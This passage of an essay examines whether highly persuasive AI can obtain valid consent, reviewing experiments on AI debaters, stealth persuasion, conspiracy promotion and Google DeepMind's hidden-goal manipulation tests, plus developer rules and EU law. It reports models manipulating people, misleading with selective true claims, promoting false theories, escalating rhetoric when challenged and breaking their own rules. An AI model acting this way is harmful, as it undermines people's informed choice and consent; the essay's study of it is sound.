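To find out why the AI did better, Hackenburg and colleagues first tried to improve the debaters. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable factual claims per conversation, but they were only about one point more persuasive, which could have been chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

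Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from the amount it could write, not from a special understanding of the people it was talking to. The restriction changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Even the restricted AI was as persuasive as coached champions, and few people who ask for consent are that persuasive.

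Length and speed probably matter because they let the AI present more information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Participants rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their sense of being understood also fell, but only about half as much. Across all the human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

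Another experiment suggests that an AI's persuasiveness doesn't depend only on the number of claims it makes. *Just the Facts* (2026) describes conversations in which an AI tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Telling it to be brief halved the length of the conversations and cut the number of claims by about a third, but did not credibly weaken the effect. Telling it to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument weakened the effect sharply. Perhaps an AI needs some facts but gains little from adding more beyond a certain point, or perhaps the cut was too small to matter.

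Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations of why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might treat a long list as a sign that the case is strong. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, but the differences matter to whether the persuasion is rational, which on Mitchell and Douglas's account requires people to act on the reasons themselves. Someone who finds one of 37 claims convincing could meet that condition, but someone who gives in because there are 37 of them, without weighing any, seems not to.

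### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested whether an AI could influence people during ordinary use. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them. The other two groups had an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation with an AI that openly tried to persuade them.

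Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's attitudes vary). One open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a policy question with two possible answers, these effects amounted to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

This is strong evidence against the fear that a chatbot could transform someone's politics by slipping arguments into everyday conversations. But it doesn't show that hiding an argument makes it weaker, because the open conversation focused on the policy, while the stealth chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

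The experiment also doesn't show that AI persuasion works only on unusual people, since participants were randomly assigned to the openly persuasive conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies because a chatbot can't force its users into such a conversation.

### Why everyday effects are smaller

The most common explanation for the gap is that AIs struggle to get people's attention outside experiments. In most experiments, researchers pay people to listen to the chatbot. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026) similarly thinks, in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, that AIs can win debates but can't make anyone listen, and finds no evidence that AI persuasion has had a large effect outside experiments.

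In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) allow for this by separating two steps: a person must receive a message before she can accept it. According to Simon, they estimate that an AI costs a campaign between $48 and $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful, but much less dramatic than the debating experiments might suggest.

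These effects also faded over time. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the policies again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

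People may be harder to persuade on subjects they already know well. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* describes an experiment in which American voters chatted for about six minutes with a bot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue.

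Most of these explanations offer little reassurance about consent. Joan's surgeon already has her attention, and Peter's provider can bring up the recordings at any time. The influence also needs to last only until the person agrees. Joan's enthusiasm for the operation might fade within a month, but by then the surgeon would have operated. An openly persuasive conversation is therefore a better guide than eight weeks of occasional remarks to what might happen when an AI asks for consent. It is still imperfect, because Joan has more reason to think carefully about her own heart than most people have to think about an economic policy.

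### Warnings, trust and arguing back

In *Just the Facts*, telling participants in advance that an AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to how much it persuaded them. Their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by about nine points. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated two points or less, with a margin of error that included zero.

The AI passed this disclosure test, but the test was partial. Participants knew what the AI was trying to do, but the warning didn't tell them how it chose its evidence. A fuller explanation may protect people better, since *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that teaching people about AI beforehand gave them some protection.

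People can even be easier to persuade when they think they are talking to an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to a chatbot, but a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued less and were persuaded more. Many thought that an AI couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

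This suggests that disclosure can discourage useful objections. If Joan's surgeon argues for an operation, Joan may object, and her objections may bring out a risk the surgeon hasn't mentioned. A patient who thinks arguing with a machine is pointless may never raise such objections.

People also struggle to learn from experience which AI systems to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. Some had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others had one that always argued for the wrong answer.

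When participants found out after each conversation whether they had been right, they learned to tell the accurate AI from the inaccurate one. The accurate AI persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the accurate AI persuaded participants 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. In a separate comparison with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

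People who give consent are often in the position of the participants who got no feedback. Joan can't find out whether the surgeon's advice was good until after the operation, and may not know even then, because she won't see what would have happened without the operation. If she has used an AI for years to plan meals and write letters, its success at those tasks is little evidence of whether she should trust it on surgery.

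### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), published in *Science*, reports three large experiments with 19 language models and 707 political issues. Further training for persuasion and instructions to use a lot of information both made the models more persuasive, but the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that these methods also tended to make them less accurate. An AI that persuades by presenting many facts might run out of true ones. Personalising arguments to each participant, which many people had feared, made little difference to how persuasive the models were.

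Persuasive AI need not be inaccurate, however. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some models made more accurate claims on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were about as likely to think a persuader had lied or made things up when many of its claims were wrong as when few were, so listeners are unlikely to stop an AI from using falsehoods.

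*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the truth has an advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the claim that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Most of these theories were false. An AI then argued for or against the theory the participant had named.

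The table shows the average change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the first three experiments. All of them used OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

| Version of the model | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 |

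Without the accuracy instruction, the AI was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. Participants thought it gave them more new information and better arguments when it promoted the theories than when it corrected them. The instruction made the AI nearly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories but barely changed its ability to correct false beliefs.

The instruction to be accurate worked partly because the model refused to promote the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often argued against it instead. But even when the model did promote the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard model's, so requiring accuracy offers protection.

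Instructing an AI to be accurate doesn't offer complete protection, because it can still mislead people with true statements. With the accuracy instruction, an automated fact-checker rated only about 6% of the claims for the theories as false, yet belief still rose, by about five points even in the most accurate quarter of those conversations. Costello and colleagues suggest that the AI emphasised suggestive facts, left out context, and combined true claims to imply something false. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) also warns that arguments can use accurate claims but mislead by omission.

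This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing selective disclosure, and it supports the worry about Joan's eight favourable findings. But the researchers compared the most accurate conversations only after seeing the results, and a few of the claims were still false. A cleaner experiment would give the AI a fixed set of true findings and compare people who hear all of them with people who hear only those that favour one side.

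The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. How safely an AI behaves when told to mislead people therefore depends heavily on how its developer trained it.

### Experiments on manipulation

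Most of these experiments test persuasion in general, without separating good reasons from tricks. Two others studied manipulation specifically. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral or a manipulative AI and gave them hypothetical decisions. Some were financial, such as which product to buy, and others were emotional, where an AI could exploit low self-esteem or pressure from friends. Participants with a manipulative AI were significantly more likely to move towards harmful options and away from the best one.

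This fits the view that manipulation can lead people to act against their own interests. But the study was small, and because participants had nothing to lose, they may have thought less carefully than they would about real money or a real friendship.

Google DeepMind's study was much larger and did include real consequences. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants considered a question about public policy, finance or health. They could then act on their conclusion, first by committing in principle and then by committing money.

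The researchers compared three conditions:

- In one, they gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use particular manipulative techniques.
- In another, they gave it a hidden goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.
- In the control condition, participants read cards that favoured one side and didn't talk to the model.

The researchers found that the model could manipulate when told to, and could change both what participants believed and what they did. The results varied between countries and subjects, so a test of the model's influence on investments in one country may reveal little about its influence on health decisions in another. The number of manipulative techniques the model used did not consistently predict how much it influenced people.

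That last result is a problem for any attempt to protect consent by counting suspicious phrases in a transcript. A model might flatter and frighten a person repeatedly without affecting her decision, or change it by leaving out one well-chosen fact. As the accounts of threats and lies imply, influence that makes no difference to a person's decision doesn't invalidate her consent, however objectionable the influence is.

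The second condition is especially relevant to Joan, because the model had to pursue a hidden goal without deceiving anyone. But the cards in the control condition were one-sided too, so the comparison measures what a conversation adds to one-sided information, not the effect of selective disclosure. Akbulut and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure of influence includes ordinary persuasion as well as manipulation. A participant might have committed money because of a trick or a good argument.

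An experiment on consent would have to find out what the person would have decided if the AI had treated her properly. Costello and colleagues did something similar for beliefs. In their first experiment, after an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory, participants had another conversation that corrected its false claims, and their belief fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. Researchers could likewise let people agree to share their data or pay for a service, then tell them what the AI had left out and ask whether they would still agree. This would show which omitted facts would have led people to refuse, but researchers would still need a theory of consent to decide which of those facts the AI should have disclosed.

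## Whether a far more capable AI can obtain valid consent

Even the AI that beat champion debaters failed to persuade about half of the people who disagreed with it. A far more capable system might persuade nearly everyone without making threats or false statements, but it isn't obvious that their agreement would be valid consent.

Suppose Peter's assistant is an AI system, and the company that runs it wants to record everything he says at home. To see whether the AI's ability matters, we can assume that nothing else is wrong with the request:

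- Peter will get the same help if he refuses, so nobody is threatening him.
- Everything the AI tells him is true, and it leaves out nothing about the recordings that he would want to know. It tells him, for example, that the company will sell them.
- The AI can simulate thousands of conversations with Peter and predict accurately how each would end. It then has the conversation that is most likely to end in a yes.

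The third feature makes this optimised persuasion, meaning the persuader chooses the content, order and timing of what it says based on their predicted effect on the listener. Peter understands what he hears, and he agrees.

### The argument against validity

A critic could argue that Peter's consent is invalid as follows:

1. Consent has authority because it expresses the consent-giver's own judgement about what to permit.
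2. An answer expresses someone's own judgement only if it depends on that judgement, so that he would have refused a proposal he had good enough reason to reject.
3. The AI could have got Peter to agree to almost anything.
4. Peter's answer therefore depended on what the AI was aiming at, and not on his own judgement.
5. His agreement therefore lacks the authority that would make it valid.

The first premise is too strong if "judgement" means careful thought, because competent adults can validly agree to things on impulse or for bad reasons. But the critic needs only the weaker claim that consent puts people in charge of certain matters. Peter is in charge of whether anyone records him only if his answer depends on what he thinks about being recorded.

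There are also reasons to doubt that any system could persuade people to agree to almost anything. Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that psychologists have to work hard to find framing effects, and that for many choices, many equivalent descriptions produce roughly the same results. McKenna notes in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that people are generally alert to signs that someone is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, so there may be a limit to how persuadable they are.

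McKenna relied on research that found AI roughly as persuasive as people, but newer systems have been much more persuasive. The improvement seems to come mainly from supplying more information, so the weakness of framing effects is little guide to how persuasive AI could become. Some convictions may still be beyond any argument, but the critic only has to show that the AI could get Peter to accept many things he would otherwise refuse, including this one.

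The move to the fourth step is less secure, because being able to get any answer is different from using that ability. Harry Frankfurt made a similar point about responsibility in 1969. He imagined someone who is ready to make Jones decide a certain way, but never has to intervene because Jones decides that way by himself. Frankfurt thought Jones was responsible for his decision even though he couldn't have decided otherwise. Suppose Peter has wanted recordings for months, and when the AI asks him a plain question, he says yes at once. The AI would have talked him round if he had hesitated, but his consent still seems valid.

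In the original case the AI did use its ability, but Peter may still have been responding to good reasons. If the AI reminded him that he had twice forgotten his doctor's instructions, and he agreed because a recording would have helped, his answer depended on his own judgement as well as on the AI's aim.

To separate the two, suppose there are 1,000 accurate and complete ways of explaining the recordings to Peter, which differ only in wording, examples, order and timing. If Peter would agree after 950 of them, the AI's choice hardly matters, because almost any honest explanation would have led to the same answer. If he would agree after only 50, an explanation picked at random would have a 5% chance of getting a yes, but the AI gets one almost every time. Peter's answer then depends much more on the AI's selection than on his opinion of being recorded.

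The critic's conclusion still doesn't follow. If a human carer had happened to use one of the 50 explanations, Peter's consent would have been valid, even though he was unlikely to give it. The AI could have used exactly the same words. The carer would have got Peter's consent by luck and so wouldn't have controlled his decision, whereas the AI did. But the accounts of threats and lies imply that control invalidates consent only if it is illegitimate, so the critic needs a further premise to explain why this kind of control is illegitimate.

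### Doctors and teachers

The AI's influence can't be illegitimate merely because the AI knows more than Peter. Joan's surgeon knows far more about hearts than Joan does, and a good teacher can often tell which example will persuade a doubtful pupil. If such differences invalidated consent, hardly any patient could consent to surgery.

But experts work under conditions that the AI in Peter's case doesn't. Joan can ask another surgeon who is just as skilled. Her surgeon owes Joan a professional duty and could lose her licence for breaching it. The surgeon also gets tired, misjudges people, and can't rehearse a conversation thousands of times, so some of her patients refuse. If every patient agreed, we would start to question how she was obtaining their consent.

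In principle, AI systems could work under similar conditions. Peter might consult a rival system, and the law might give the company duties like a doctor's. McKenna's main worry about persuasive AI, however, is that there may be few real rivals. He compares AI systems to the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught argument for money and would argue for any conclusion, whether or not they accepted it. Only a few companies can afford to build the most capable systems, and each can produce as many "arguers for hire" as it likes. These companies could therefore decide which arguments people hear, even if everyone involved means well.

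The scale of the influence also makes it harder to find independent advice. A surgeon who is too keen on operating influences her own patients, but their friends and relatives have usually never met her. If one AI system is asking millions of people for the same permission, Peter's friends may have been talking to it too, so their advice may not be independent of it.

Children's consent provides a better argument that the gap in ability matters by itself. A ten-year-old can validly swap toys with another ten-year-old, but she can't validly sell her bicycle to an adult who talks her into it. She is equally competent in both cases, so it seems to matter who is asking. A far more capable AI might have a similar advantage over Peter. Yet we don't object when a teacher talks the same child into joining the choir, with her parents' knowledge. The bicycle sale seems wrong because the adult used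 his advantage for himself and nobody was looking out for her.

Some philosophers think power over another person is objectionable even if its holder never uses it. According to Philip Pettit, a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere with him at any time. We might likewise say that Peter isn't in charge of his home if the AI could change his mind whenever the company wished. This is a good reason not to let a company have such power, but a weaker reason to think that all of Peter's consent is invalid, including his consent to the recordings he had wanted for months.

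The law sometimes disregards a person's agreement because of the other party's power. In the United States, for example, a federal prison guard who has sex with a prisoner can't defend himself by saying that the prisoner consented. But guards control prisoners' privileges and safety, so a prisoner can rarely be sure that refusing will have no bad consequences. The AI has power over what Peter thinks but not over what will happen to him if he says no, and he knows this.

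### What a convincing argument is worth

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, published in Philosophy & Technology in 2026, describes a different problem with a persuader this good. It argues that within our lifetimes AI will become far more persuasive than people, and may well not be reliably truthful. If so, we will lose some of our warrant (roughly, our entitlement) to hold beliefs we form through argument.

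Philosophers use the term "undercutting defeat" for losing a reason to believe something without gaining evidence that it is false. If a wall looks red to you and you then learn that a red lamp is shining on it, the way it looks is no longer a good reason to think it is red, though you have no new evidence that it is white. Similarly, learning that a highly persuasive AI produced an argument may mean that finding the argument convincing is no longer a good reason to accept its conclusion, even though this doesn't show that the conclusion is false.

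Suppose Joan is 50% confident that an operation is worthwhile. A skilled human debater would convince her 60% of the time if it is worthwhile and 30% of the time if it isn't. If the debater convinces her, her odds should double, so she should be about 67% confident. Now suppose an AI would convince her 98% of the time if the operation is worthwhile and 96% of the time if it isn't. If the AI convinces her, her odds should barely change, leaving her about 50.5% confident.

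This assumes that Joan can judge an argument only by whether it convinces her. If she can check every step, it doesn't matter who produced it. So McKenna thinks it isn't irrational to change your mind because an AI gave you good arguments. He accepts that we often have to judge factual claims by how much we trust their source, but he sees no reason to trust AI less than people, who also lie and make mistakes. That reply is weaker when applied to a system much more persuasive than any person. People are often unreliable, but they are also bad at making falsehoods convincing, which gives their listeners some protection.

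Peter's AI says only true things, but whether he is warranted in believing it depends on what he has reason to think about it. If he knows that many persuasive systems mislead people and he can't tell whether his is one of them, he has less reason to trust its arguments, even though they are sound. If he responds by becoming suspicious of all arguments, he will reject good advice along with bad.

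None of this directly invalidates Peter's consent, because valid consent doesn't require warranted beliefs. Someone can validly give money to an honest charity that she trusts for no good reason. The paper's argument matters to consent because it implies that if the AI would have convinced Peter whether or not the recordings were good for him, his agreement is almost no evidence that they are.

### Three positions

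Philosophers could hold that only the method of persuasion matters, which would make Peter's consent valid because he knew the facts and was free to refuse. They could instead hold that a large enough gap in ability invalidates consent by itself, or that the gap matters only if the persuader's aims conflict with the person's and the person cannot independently check what the persuader says.

The table shows what each position implies about four versions of the case. In the last three, the AI chooses the conversation most likely to end in a yes.

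| Version | Only the method matters | The gap matters by itself | Conflicting aims and no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI asks a plain question and Peter agrees at once | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| The AI seeks agreement only to serve Peter's own purposes | Valid | Invalid | Valid |
| The AI seeks agreement because the company will profit, and nobody else advises Peter | Valid | Invalid | Invalid |
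| The company will profit, but Peter first consults an equally capable adviser who has no stake in his answer | Valid | Invalid | Valid |

The view that a gap in capability is enough to invalidate consent is hard to accept, because it implies that a sufficiently capable AI could never get valid consent to anything, however useful. If a medical system were much better than any surgeon, Joan couldn't validly consent to its treatment even if she begged for it. People would lose the power to permit things they want, and so would have less control over their lives.

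The view that only the method matters avoids this, but it needs an account of what counts as a method. If it is enough to tell the truth, disclose the facts and make no threats, Peter's consent is valid in every version. But choosing a conversation because it will work is also a method, and on Klenk's account it may be manipulative, since the AI would have chosen the same conversation even if it had revealed no reasons to Peter. Yet an AI that served Peter's own purposes might choose its words in the same way, and it would be strange if he couldn't validly accept its help.

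The third position explains why these two cases differ. If the AI seeks agreement only when a proposal suits Peter's purposes, his agreement is good evidence that the proposal does suit them. His answer still varies with what he has reason to accept, even though the AI chooses the words. If the AI seeks agreement whenever the company will profit, his answer no longer varies in this way unless there is some other safeguard, such as an adviser who would have told him to refuse a proposal that didn't suit him.

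It also fits the best account of deception. The AI has told Peter everything about the recordings, but not that he would have refused after 950 of the 1,000 honest explanations, which might change his mind. An assistant that Peter has relied on for three years plausibly owes him this fact, though a car dealer's software might not owe it to a customer. On Bromwich and Millum's account, Peter's consent may therefore be invalid.

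A large gap in ability therefore matters partly because of what the more capable party knows. A surgeon may suspect that Joan will respond better to "90% survive" than to "10% die", but the surgeon doesn't know that Joan would refuse if she heard the second version. The better a system can predict someone's answers, the better it can predict what would change them, and the harder it is for the company to say it didn't know that a fact mattered.

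It may be hard to tell whether an AI's aims conflict with a person's. An AI might sincerely pursue what its designers think is best for Peter, while he cares more about his privacy than they think he should. Good intentions don't remove that conflict, any more than they entitled Anna to decide what Bob should believe about abortion. OpenAI takes the same view in a passage of its published rules for its models, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model should raise considerations that the user may have overlooked and help him reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he might eventually decide as a decision he has already made. Even if the AI could correctly predict that Peter would accept the recordings after a year of thought, he hasn't accepted them yet.

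Most real conflicts are partial. The company wants Peter's data, but it also wants him to remain a satisfied customer. If validity is all or nothing, we have to draw a somewhat arbitrary line between minor conflicts and serious ones. This is a problem for the third position, though theories of coercion face it too.

### Influence without intention

Peter may complain that the AI manipulated him, but an AI system may be incapable of manipulating anyone. Most accounts of manipulation require an intention, and deceiving someone usually involves trying to give him a false belief. Many people doubt that AI systems have intentions or any other mental states.

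The same doubt arises about persuasion. McKenna thinks persuasion is intentional by definition, and he sees little promise in changing the definition or arguing that AI systems have minds. He follows Luciano Floridi in treating AI as a persuasive technology, like radio or television. On this view, strictly speaking, the company persuades Peter using the AI. Mitchell and Douglas's conditions for rational persuasion then apply to the company.

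This works well when the company knows what its system is telling people. McKenna admits that the case is less clear when the company doesn't know, but suggests it may be enough that the company intends people to respond to some reasons or other. A company might not intend even that. If it sets the system to obtain as many agreements as possible, the system might ask Peter in the evening, when he is lonely, much as the shopping website ended up shaming its customers.

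Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated. This avoids the problem, because we can ask whether Peter was manipulated without knowing whether the AI has a mind. Klenk thinks we can ask the same about someone whose video recommendations gradually lead him to believe an election was stolen.

He also argues that a belief can be true and still result from manipulation. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how Iago brought him to believe it. Likewise, the company can't answer Peter's complaint just by showing that everything he now believes is true.

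Whether the AI had intentions matters less for consent than for blame. The company is the consent-receiver, and it has both intentions and duties. Suppose a surgeon gives Joan a leaflet in which a printing fault has turned "10%" into "1%". Nobody meant to mislead Joan, and the surgeon may have checked the leaflets with reasonable care. But she owed Joan the correct figure and didn't give it, so Joan's consent seems invalid. Similarly, if the company owes Peter a request that doesn't exploit his loneliness, it fails him when its software makes one that does, even if nobody planned it.

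An AI system might also have aims that its company neither shares nor knows about. The company would then be more like the tattooist who benefits from someone else's threat. By Kiener's standard, the company couldn't rely on Peter's consent if it could have prevented the manipulation without unreasonable burden. It usually could have, because it built the system and can test it.

### What each safeguard would repair

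If an AI's influence threatens consent in several ways, each will need different safeguards. Refusing to use AI at all would also have drawbacks. Koralus argues that as life becomes more complicated, people who get no help from AI may be unable to pursue their aims effectively, while those who let it frame their choices may stop governing themselves. Peter, for example, may need an AI to explain the company's terms.

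One safeguard is to disclose the AI's aims and methods. This would give Peter facts he is owed, including that the company profits if he agrees and that the AI chose its words by predicting his reactions. Disclosure might not change his answer, since a warning made no detectable difference in *Just the Facts*. But it can make consent valid without changing the outcome, just as Joan's consent can be valid if her surgeon tells her about a more accurate scan and she declines it.

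However, the disclosure must not be part of the optimised conversation. If the AI decides how and when to explain its methods, it can choose the explanation that worries Peter least. So someone else should write the disclosure, and everyone should get the same one.

An AI could avoid giving one-sided evidence by presenting both sides. McKenna quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that someone who "knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that". But the same AI would be writing both sides, and it could make the case for refusing consent accurate but dull. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion* mentions philosophers who give slanted summaries of the arguments for and against their own views, and McKenna considers this manipulative even if they write in a neutral style. Mill thought we should hear opposing arguments from people who actually believe them, not only from our own teachers.

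An independent adviser would give Peter the check he lacks. The corrective conversations that Costello and colleagues tested suggest this could work. But in Peter's case there are no false claims to correct, so his adviser would have to notice what the company's AI had emphasised and what it had played down. Noticing this probably requires another AI of similar ability.

The adviser must also be independent of the company that supplies the persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, warn that suppliers could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to the best systems. If Peter's adviser and the company's assistant run on the same model, he hasn't really had a second opinion. People will also disagree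 about which advisers are neutral. McKenna predicts such disagreement under any rules for persuasive AI, since a person who distrusts vaccines will distrust a chatbot that recommends them, however carefully its designers followed the rules.

Peter can't easily do the adviser's job himself by arguing back. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) describes a study of 244 management consultants who used a language model for their work. When they challenged its analyses, it tended to argue harder instead of reconsidering, adding appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. Koralus would instead design AI systems to ask people probing questions, as Socrates did, and let them reach their own conclusions. Such a system would make a good adviser, though the choice of questions can steer people too.

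Time to reconsider would help if the AI succeeded by catching Peter at the right moment. If he agreed on a lonely evening, he could change his mind the next morning. The effects of AI persuasion also fade over several months, but nobody knows whether a week would be long enough. Waiting won't help if the AI keeps talking to Peter every day in the meantime. Being able to withdraw his consent later and have the recordings deleted will help him more. Joan can't undo an operation, so she needs the delay beforehand.

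The most thorough safeguard is to forbid persuasion by the party seeking consent. The company could describe the recordings and answer Peter's questions, but not try to get him to agree. Of the 1,000 explanations in the example, it would have to choose one without predicting his answer. If he would agree after only 50 of them, it would have about a 5% chance of getting his consent. His answer would again depend mainly on what he thinks of the recordings.

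A complete ban would have a serious drawback, because explanations are often better when they suit the listener. Peter may understand a comparison with his old answering machine but be baffled by a page about data storage. The rule should therefore allow the company to adapt an explanation to help him understand the recordings, but not to get him to agree to them. What the company rewards its system for shows which it is doing. A system that adapts for understanding is rewarded when Peter can correctly say what the recordings involve, even if he then refuses them.

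The ban would also prevent some good advice, since Joan's surgeon both recommends operations and asks permission to perform them. So the ban makes more sense for recordings that the company wants for itself than for treatment that Joan needs. When the same party has to give advice and seek consent, an independent adviser is a better safeguard.

### Developers' rules and the law

AI developers and lawmakers have adopted or proposed rules against manipulation. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to avoid "actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". The document counts false impressions created with true statements as deception, forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and treats it as a bad sign if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using its models for "manipulation,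 for undermining human autonomy", and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI left principles of this kind unchanged when it revised the document in October 2026. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in his 2025 book *Manipulation*, proposes a right not to be manipulated, meaning a right against trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act already bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if those techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

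It is unclear how many of these rules would protect Peter. The AI told him the truth and may not have tricked him or exploited any weakness. Anthropic's point about disclosure applies most directly, because a system might well be uncomfortable telling him that it had rejected 950 honest explanations to find one he would accept. OpenAI's emphasis on autonomy also supports protecting him. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revised document says models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

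Models don't always follow such rules. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. The audited models were much less capable than today's. A more persuasive system could do more damage when it broke the rules.

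The European ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company couldn't escape it by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's decision. But Peter would struggle to show that an AI had impaired his ability to make an informed choice when it had given him every relevant fact, or that the recordings had seriously harmed him. If he failed, the ban wouldn't stop the company from using the system, but the company would still need his valid consent before it recorded him.
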